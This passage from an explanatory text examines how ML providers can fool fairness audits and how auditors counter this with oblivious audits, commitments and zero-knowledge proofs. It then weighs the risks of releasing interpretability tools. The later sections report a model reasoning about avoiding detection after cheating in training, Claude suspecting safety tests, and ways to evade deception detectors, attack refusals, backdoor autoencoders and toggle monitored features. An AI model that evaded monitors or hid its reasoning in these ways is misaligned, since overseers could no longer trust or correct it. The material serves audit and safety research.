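1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 40 of the 400 applicants lived in the neighbourhood, four false answers would be enough, and 60 checks would catch at least one of them only 45% of the time.

The auditor can do better by choosing which decisions to check. If the lender has falsified only residents' refusals, 20 of about 120 are false, and checking 17 of the 120 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false refusal. The lender could instead falsely refuse people from elsewhere, so the auditor should check some of their refusals too.

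The lender must not recognise the checks, or it will answer those truthfully. If it recognises a fifth of them, the chance of catching it with 60 random checks falls to 91%. Several kinds of audit try to keep the provider from knowing which answers matter, while others need no secret:

| Audit | What the auditor receives | What the provider must not know | What the audit guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
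| Two sources | Official answers and the answers ordinary users get | Which users work for the auditor | A known chance of detecting a mismatch |
| Prior knowledge | Answers on cases whose correct outcome the auditor knows | The cases and outcomes | Limits on how far the answers can stray from the truth |
| Oblivious | Answers to some cases from a long list | Which cases the auditor picked | The provider can't falsify only the cases that count |
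| Tests of a submitted sample | The sample, plus the full data for comparison | Ideally, which tests the auditor will use | Limits on how unrepresentative the sample can be |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof about a secret model | Nothing | The provider did the stated calculation on the model it committed to |
| Full access | Weights, code or training data | Nothing | The auditor can repeat the calculations |

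### Comparing the audit with what customers see

An auditor who sees only an interface that the provider controls can't detect false answers that meet the fairness limit. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore add a second source, such as the provider's public website, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). They cite researchers who compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one during the 2024 European elections and found significant discrepancies.

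Answers from a provider's audit interface and its public website rarely match perfectly. A recruitment company's audit interface may ask for an applicant's gender, for example, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, a method that was right for 94.2% of a set of French names. At that accuracy, even an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor therefore raises an alarm only if there are more than about a dozen mismatches, which would be too many to blame on wrong guesses.

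Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this on the Adult census data with a provider that falsified 32% of women's unfavourable answers, enough to pass an ordinary audit. The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the fraud with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The paper's formula gives almost certain detection for the same numbers, so 70% is the safer figure for planning an audit.

The provider must not influence the estimate of how accurate the matching is. If the provider persuaded the auditor that the guesses were right only 80% of the time, about 25 mismatches would look normal. The auditor's test users must also look like ordinary customers, for example by using different internet addresses. For a lender, real customers' letters could serve as the second source.

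### Using outcomes the auditor already knows

An auditor may not know the provider's real decisions but may know the correct answers for some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with a private set of such cases. The auditor flags the provider as dishonest if its answers on them contain more errors than a reasonable model would make.

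The auditor has to keep the cases secret. A provider that knew them could search for answers that are both fair enough and accurate enough, and the theory assumes that such answers exist. If the auditor relies on a public dataset, the provider can prepare for the audit.

Secrecy is not always enough. The chance of detection depends on how unequal the correct answers are, and falls to zero if they satisfy the fairness measure perfectly. For example, if residents repay as reliably as everyone else, a lender that fakes equal approval rates may bring its answers closer to the correct ones. The test is therefore weakest when differences in repayment cannot justify unequal approval rates. It is also hard to use on loans, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

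In experiments on US employment records and celebrity photographs, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the error limit using the best accuracy they had achieved on each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise smiles, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero. In the other three experiments, providers could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. On a harder task, an auditor who set a strict limit would wrongly accuse honest providers.

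### Hiding which cases count

The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues proposed in August 2026 keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor will read:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a long list of applications, say 2,000.
2. The lender records a decision on each one. It sends the auditor a short digest of the whole table, which reveals no decisions but prevents the lender from changing them later.
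3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those decisions, without the lender learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares some answers with true decisions obtained elsewhere.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains four decisions, (1, 0, 0, 1), and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each number in the list (0, 0, 1, 0) and sends the encrypted list to the lender. The lender multiplies each decision by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, without being able to read the encrypted numbers or the total. The total is an encrypted 0, which is the third decision, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

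A retrieval took about 0.12 seconds from a one-gibibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one. The lender has to run its model on all 2,000 applications, but the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400.

The lender can still falsify answers throughout the list. With equal groups, 100 false answers would bring the gap on the whole list down to 0.10. But random samples vary, so the lender would still fail about half the time. To pass about 95% of the time, it would have to falsify about 170 answers, or 8.5%. The auditor could then catch it 95% of the time with 34 random checks instead of about 60. The auditor needs fewer checks only because of this safety margin. Without any checks, the lender could answer the whole list with its clean formula.

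Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for three datasets, with a list twice as long as the sample. Their provider wants to hide half of its gap, and the auditor has 50 checks, a fifth of which the provider recognises. These are three of the seven settings:

| Data | Groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
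|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults | Gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is probably overstated. The formula sets the safety margin so high that in all seven settings the provider would have to erase its whole gap, not just half of it. On COMPAS, ordinary sampling statistics suggest that a margin of about 0.02 would let a cheating provider pass around 80% of the time. The provider would then need about 100 false answers instead of 156, and the chance of detection would be about 75% instead of 90%.

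The hate speech result shows that the method helps little when the gap is small and one group makes up only 8% of the list. The list must also resemble the provider's real customers, or passing the audit is weak evidence of how the model treats them.

### Testing a sample that the company chose

Some audits let the company choose the data. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* showed how a company could publish a misleading sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* later examined whether a supervisory authority with the company's full data could detect such a sample.

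The auditor uses the same ratio of approval rates as New York's audits and requires it to be at least 0.8. In one type of fraud, the company leaves every record unchanged but makes some records, such as those of approved members of the disadvantaged group, more likely to enter the sample. It changes these probabilities as little as possible. Other methods alter the records.

The authority uses seven statistical tests. Most of them draw many honest samples of the same size and check whether the submitted sample differs from the full data more than 95% of those do. The simulated company knows the tests, generates 100 samples at each fairness target, and keeps the fairest one that passes all seven. The results for four of the seven datasets were:

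| Data | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, sample of 10% | Highest undetected ratio, sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The tests prevented the company from reaching 0.8 on Adult and on public coverage. They failed on the bank data, where only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome, so changing a few records made a large difference. Larger samples made cheating harder on every dataset in the table.

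An authority with the full data can also calculate the true ratio, so it needs the tests mainly to show that the company submitted a doctored sample. A simpler protection is to let the auditor draw the sample.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every query honestly and switch models afterwards. To stay consistent with the audit, the new model only has to match the answers that the auditor recorded.

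Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove how much freedom this leaves a provider whose models can fit any pattern of decisions. The gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on which group the model favours, so the full range has a width of 2. If the auditor has tested a share a₁ of one group and a₀ of the other, the width that remains is:

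2 − a₁ − a₀

Testing 40% of each group leaves a width of 1.2. The formula doesn't depend on which members of each group the auditor tests, so no method of choosing queries can beat random sampling.

Godinot and colleagues compared linear models, perceptrons (another simple type), decision trees and boosted trees, with an audit of 10% of each dataset. The better a type of model could fit arbitrary labels, the more room it left for manipulation. On the large Adult dataset, linear models and perceptrons left very little room, while the most flexible models allowed almost the full range of manipulation. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could be hard to audit.

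The original loan model is among the easiest to audit. If the lender has promised to keep using a linear model, it can't change the model without contradicting at least one of the four scores that let a rival copy it.

Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated in August 2026 how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit if its model can fit any decisions:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

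N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor tests, and s is the size of the larger group. In the lender's batch of 100 applicants, N is 40 (20 refused people from elsewhere and 20 approved residents). If the auditor tests 20 of these 40, the lender can reverse the other 20 and widen the gap from 0.20 to 0.60. A representative sample of 20 applicants would include only about eight of the 40, so the lender could widen the gap to 0.84.

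This is a worst case, because few companies want to discriminate as much as possible. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were smaller than the formula gives for an unrestricted company. Larger audits reduced the increases but did not eliminate them.

### Proving something about a secret model

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor detect whether the lender later switches models. The lender uses its model's weights to compute a short string and publishes it. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender can't later pass off different weights as the ones used to compute it. The lender can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing the weights.

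*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to let the public verify a neural network's fairness. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) derives limits on a model's unfairness and proves them without revealing the model. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters. A model of that size is ample for a typical lender, but the largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Each proof also covers only the definition of fairness that its designers chose.

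Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the idea to LIME. An applicant receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The proof covers each stage of the calculation:

1. The lender commits to a random number in advance, and the applicant supplies another. The sum determines which altered copies LIME uses, so the lender can't keep rerunning LIME until it likes the result.
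2. The lender proves that the committed model gave the stated answer on every copy.
3. The lender fits LIME's simple model outside the proof, then proves that the fit is close to the best possible. This takes less work than proving every step of the search.

For networks with two layers of 16 units and LIME explanations based on 300 copies, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes per proof on a server with 64 processors. The applicant could check the 13-kilobyte proof in about 0.12 seconds. A variant that first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes. The method requires rounding the network's weights, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

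If everyone receives proofs for the same published commitment, the lender can no longer invent a new model to justify each refusal. But a valid proof can still accompany a misleading explanation. Suppose the lender commits to the scaffolded model that hides the neighbourhood penalty from LIME. The proof is valid because the lender followed the procedure correctly, and it may lead the applicant to trust the explanation more.

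Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a provider from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model. That would help only if someone also examined the training data and the stated training goal, because a provider can prove that it followed a training procedure even if the procedure was designed to deceive.

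### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with the weights can run the model directly and look for scaffolding. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than queries. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much internal access helps with three tasks, compared with more queries or more computing power (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

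In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to a classifier's internal activity reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With enough computing power, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

Access mattered much more in the second task, where a provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes/no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Adding the raw score and all three hidden layers raised the AUC to about 0.69 on average. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. The first hidden layer helped because it retains more information about the input, which makes a mismatch easier to spot.

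The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, detectors averaged an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). Deeper access added little. With full access and the most data, the AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on new kinds, so a detector that does well in development may fail in a real audit.

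These results are evidence against using a single access rule for all audits. An auditor who only wants to measure approval rates may do better with more queries than with access to the weights. The experiment probably understates the value of full access for detecting manipulation, because an auditor with the weights can recompute any answer exactly. But recomputing answers doesn't show that the provider uses those weights for its customers, so the auditor also needs a commitment or a comparison with real decisions.

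Full access puts trade secrets and personal data at risk, so even honest providers have reason to limit it. Having auditors work on the provider's premises reduces that risk but doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Even if the model's weights stay on the provider's premises, auditors need the authority to choose their own tests and publish their conclusions.

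## Deciding what interpretability results to release

An auditor who is free to publish must still decide how much evidence to release with the conclusions. Developers and academics face the same choice with interpretability results, meaning anything they learn or build while studying how a model works internally. They need to ask who would gain something they couldn't compute themselves (the idea behind marginal leakage) and whether anyone could undo the release.

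### Five kinds of release

| What is released | Who gains something they couldn't compute | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A general method | People who have a model's weights but would not have invented the method | No |
| A finding about one model | For a closed model, everyone outside the company | No, but changing the model can make the finding out of date |
| A trained tool, such as a sparse autoencoder | People who have the weights but lack the computing power or skill to train the tool | No, once people have downloaded it |
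| Stored activations | Anyone who has not seen the prompts | No, and later tools may reveal more |
| A live explanation service | People who can't run the model themselves | Yes for future answers, no for past ones |

How much an output reveals can depend on the model. A gradient reveals almost nothing new about an open-weight model, because the weights are already public, but it reveals a lender's secret formula.

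Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible. The descriptions can be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text being described. Existing methods recover prompts from activations more exactly, but the new tool shows why a release can become riskier over time, since someone who saved a file of activations in 2024 could apply a tool from 2026 to it if they can run the model that produced them.

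The same work produced a finding about Claude that outsiders could not have made, because Claude's weights are secret. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs in 16% of cases that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. This finding helps anyone who relies on safety tests, and it's hard to see what an attacker would do with it. So the fact that a result tells outsiders a lot they could not have learned themselves is not in itself a reason to withhold it.

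### The debate over publishing

AI safety researchers argued openly in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability results. They all wanted to understand neural networks better, but some feared that publishing the results would mainly help companies build more powerful models before anyone could control them.

Publishing interpretability results lets other people find mistakes. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly. Researchers can resolve such a conflict only if both teams publish what they did. Publishing also brings in students and academics, who need papers for their careers and can't build on work they never see.

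The software libraries that people use to train neural networks became good because thousands of users reported faults and made small changes. If interpretability progresses in the same way, keeping results secret will slow it a great deal. Secrecy will slow it less if progress depends on a few big insights that a small group could reach alone.

Those who favour caution describe three ways in which interpretability could speed up AI development. A discovery might directly suggest a better design or inspire one, or a tool might help engineers find faults faster. The standard example is H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Its designers said they were inspired by Anthropic's research on induction heads, the parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text. The usual design compares every token with every other, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes about 100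 times as much computation for that step, compared with about 13 times as much with H3. Another efficient design, Hyena, built on H3.

Defenders of openness replied in 2023 that they knew of no such design that had lasted in the leading models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by contrast, argues that sustained study of attention has led to numerous fundamental improvements. The paper makes this point to defend the field, but the point also supports the case for caution. However, the paper counts informal, ad hoc analyses as interpretability, so it doesn't show that the more structured research would have the same effect.

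Supporters and opponents of publishing both argue from the fact that far more people work on making models more capable than on understanding them. Supporters infer that each paper helps the smaller field proportionally more, while opponents infer that the larger field will make more use of any insight useful to both. Who is right depends on the result. A new example of a known mechanism offers little help to someone designing a faster model, but a general theory of how networks store information might help them a lot.

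Interpretability research's harmless record is also weak evidence that it will stay harmless. Tools that reveal little about a network are unlikely to help anybody, but a tool good enough to expose a deceptive plan might also show engineers how to improve the model. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders for both purposes on a small scale. Their output suggested that a model that had cheated on a training task was considering how to avoid detection. They also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of another model answer some English questions in other languages. Correcting that fault would make the model both more predictable and a better product.

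Publishing a tool that detects deception may also make it less reliable. If a developer trains a model until the detector stops flagging it, the model may have learned to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. A future model might also read how the detector works. This matters more now that companies want to monitor activations directly. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work aimed at effects within about 18 months. One reason is concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their reasoning traces reveal fewer problems.

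One proposed compromise is to publish in stages. Researchers would first show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, then perhaps post it on a specialist forum, and only later release it to everyone. They would publish low-risk work widely from the start. Some supporters of caution would go further and build a network of organisations that share results with each other and promise not to use them to make models more capable.

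Critics of staged publication object that it would make newcomers too anxious to publish ordinary work, and that researchers should usually avoid projects whose results are too dangerous to share. Sharing results within a closed network also requires trusting its members, some of whom may work for competing companies. Staged publication makes most sense for details of a detector in active use and for insights that would change how people build models. It makes less sense when a company cites an interpretability result as evidence that its product is safe, because outsiders then need enough detail to check the claim.

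### Help for attackers and defenders

In 2025, researchers found that knowing a language model's internals greatly reduced the resources needed to attack its refusals. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, October 2026) showed that attackers can tamper with interpretability tools themselves.

The same kind of tool can also protect a model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, added autoencoders to six open-weight models and tested whether attacks built against one model also worked on another. These are the median success rates for two types of attack:

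| Model used to build the attack | Model attacked | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 8.75% | 15.25% |
| With autoencoder | With autoencoder | 2.65% | 5.35% |
| Ordinary | With autoencoder | 7.50% | 8.20% |
| With autoencoder | Ordinary | 12.65% | 11.90% |

Attacks were much less likely to transfer when both models had an autoencoder. But attacks built against a model with an autoencoder worked better on models without one than vice versa, so autoencoders may help only those who install them. The last two rows also include pairs of models that differ only in whether they have an autoencoder, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the first two.

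Saiyed and colleagues used autoencoders that had already been trained and released for their experiment. The main difficulty with withholding such tools is that a determined attacker may be able to train one, while a small defensive team may not have the money.

### What laboratories have released

In 2025 and 2026, two large developers released interpretability tools for anyone to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs, which partly show the internal steps behind a model's output. The company wrote that understanding of AI lags far behind AI's capabilities, and that it hoped others would use the software to study models and would also improve the software. In May 2026, Anthropic released the code for natural language autoencoders, trained versions for several open models, and a public demonstration.

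Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models. A transcoder imitates one of a network's calculations using sparse features. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google compares the original Gemma Scope to a microscope and wants researchers to look for differences between a model's output and its internal state, which could reveal safety risks.

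These releases covered tools for models whose weights were already public. Anthropic published findings about Claude but released trained tools only for other models. This limit is sensible because the tools mainly offer time savings and convenience to people who already have the weights. But it also means outsiders can't use the released tools to check what Anthropic says about Claude's internal states.

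Anthropic's two announcements give reasons for individual releases, but they don't set out a general policy, discuss misuse, or say when the company would withhold a tool. A written policy would help outsiders tell whether a company is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. Companies that publish these tools also hide their commercial models' full reasoning traces, so a company that shares its methods won't necessarily share explanations of its models.

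The case for wider access is strongest where a tool helps auditors. Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, an auditor with the tool found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, so not finding a hidden motivation in such an audit would be weak evidence that a model has none.

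### Which controls close which paths

Developers who release explanations can limit the risk by giving less detail, limiting queries, giving different people different levels of access, and deleting stored explanations after a time. Each control works on some of the five ways to obtain an explanation and leaves others open:

| Path | Less detail | Query limits | Tiered access | Retention limits |
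|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service returns the explanation | Each answer reveals less | Slow the attack | Keeps details from ordinary callers | No effect |
| The attacker derives it from predictions | No effect unless predictions are also coarser | Slow the attack | No effect unless it also covers predictions | No effect |
| The attacker gets somebody else's report | A stolen report reveals less | No effect on the theft | Fewer people hold detailed reports | Remove the provider's old copies |
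| An insider uses internal data | No effect | No effect | Fewer insiders have access | Remove old logs and activations |
| The provider publishes a surrogate | Helps only before publication | No effect | Helps only before publication | No effect |

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all five paths. The controls act at different places. For example, deleting the provider's copy of a letter doesn't remove the applicant's copy, and access to a surrogate is no longer restricted once someone publishes the surrogate.

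None of the four controls replaces testing a surrogate for leaks before publication. Oksuz and colleagues report that leaks about which records were in the training data depended on the surrogate's fidelity to the original model and on overfitting, so a more accurate surrogate may also be riskier. For stored reports, they recommend encrypting the files, logging access and limiting each employee's access to what their job requires.

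### The lender's explanation service

The lender has to give refused applicants useful reasons without exposing their data or making its model very easy to copy. A letter with every Shapley value would let a thief recover the applicant's income, debt and time in the job. The lender could instead give only the highest debt at which it would have approved the application.

For the refused applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in the job, that limit is £23,750. A thief who already knows the lender's formula can work out only that:

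0.5·income + 0.3·years = 0.8 · 2.375 + 0.2 = 2.1

An income of £30,000 and two years in the job fit this equation, but so do an income of £36,000 and one year. The thief also learns that the applicant's debt is above £23,750, but not the exact amount. The shorter letter therefore protects the applicant much better while still giving them a specific claim to test.

It does little to protect the model. A rival could submit invented applications, each with enough debt for a refusal, and compare the limits. The last column shows what happens if the lender rounds each limit down to a multiple of £5,000:

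| Income | Years in the job | Exact debt limit | Rounded debt limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 2 | £23,750 | £20,000 |
| £40,000 | 2 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| £30,000 | 3 | £27,500 | £25,000 |
| £130,000 | 2 | £86,250 | £85,000 |

From the first three exact limits, the rival can work out that £10,000 more income raises the limit by £6,250 and another year in the job raises it by £3,750. Since the lender's rule is linear, the rival now knows all of it. Rounding the limits makes these effects look like £10,000 and £5,000. But the rival can get close to the true income effect by comparing incomes that are further apart. Between the first and last rows, the rounded limit rises by £65,000 for £100,000 more income, or £6,500 for each £10,000.

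Rounding also harms honest applicants, who would pay off £20,000 of debt when £16,250 was enough. The lender would do better to verify each applicant's identity, income and debts, and then send exact limits. An anonymous online calculator could give only a rough indication of eligibility and restrict repeated use. Three real customers could still compare their letters and work out the rule. The lender should probably accept this for such a simple model, because the same comparison lets customers discover a hidden penalty.

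The lender's release decision would then be:

- Verified applicants receive the decision, the main reasons and an exact debt limit.
- Courts, authorities and appointed auditors can also see the model, the Shapley values and the comparison data, in confidence.
- The public sees approval rates for different groups, but no surrogate unless the lender has tested it for leaks.
- The lender deletes detailed explanations when the time for complaints and audits has passed. Deleting them sooner would protect applicants from theft but could destroy the evidence that two refusals contradict each other.

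These measures don't stop a rival from testing decisions or an authorised employee from misusing the data, so the lender still has to watch for unusual applications and log access to its internal files.

### A feature dictionary for an open-weight model

A feature dictionary is a trained sparse autoencoder together with labels for its features. Suppose a developer has made one for a model whose weights are public, and some of the dictionary's features seem to be active when the model refuses a harmful request.

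Withholding the whole dictionary would do little to protect the model, because anyone with the weights can train another autoencoder. But good labels take work to produce, and they could help both attackers and defenders find the parts of the model that matter most. The developer should therefore decide separately whether to release the autoencoder, its labels, the example texts and any findings about the model's weaknesses.

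The autoencoder is the easiest to justify releasing, since it helps researchers who can't afford to train one and lets them check the developer's claims. Ordinary labels also seem worth releasing, with a warning that some may be wrong. Any example texts showing what activates a feature should come from public sources, because using users' conversations would publish private data.

A finding that makes the model's refusals easier to bypass needs more caution. The developer could show it to companies that run the model before publishing it, so that they can add safeguards outside the model. But nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model the way a software company can replace a faulty program for its customers, and people who run their own copies may add no safeguards. Delaying publication therefore gives responsible operators time to prepare but doesn't remove the weakness.

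Query limits and retention limits don't affect a dictionary that people can download and keep, and tiered access works only before the public release. The developer can at least publish a fingerprint of the files, a short string calculated from their contents, so that users can detect an altered copy. A fingerprint doesn't protect users if the original publisher is dishonest, so a company should also test how its complete system behaves with the tool installed.

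A company that uses the public dictionary to monitor its own service should keep secret which features trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues found that an attacker with access to a model could often switch a chosen feature on or off, so publishing a list of monitored features would show attackers which ones to target. The company could still give the list to an auditor and publish how often the monitor misses harmful requests.
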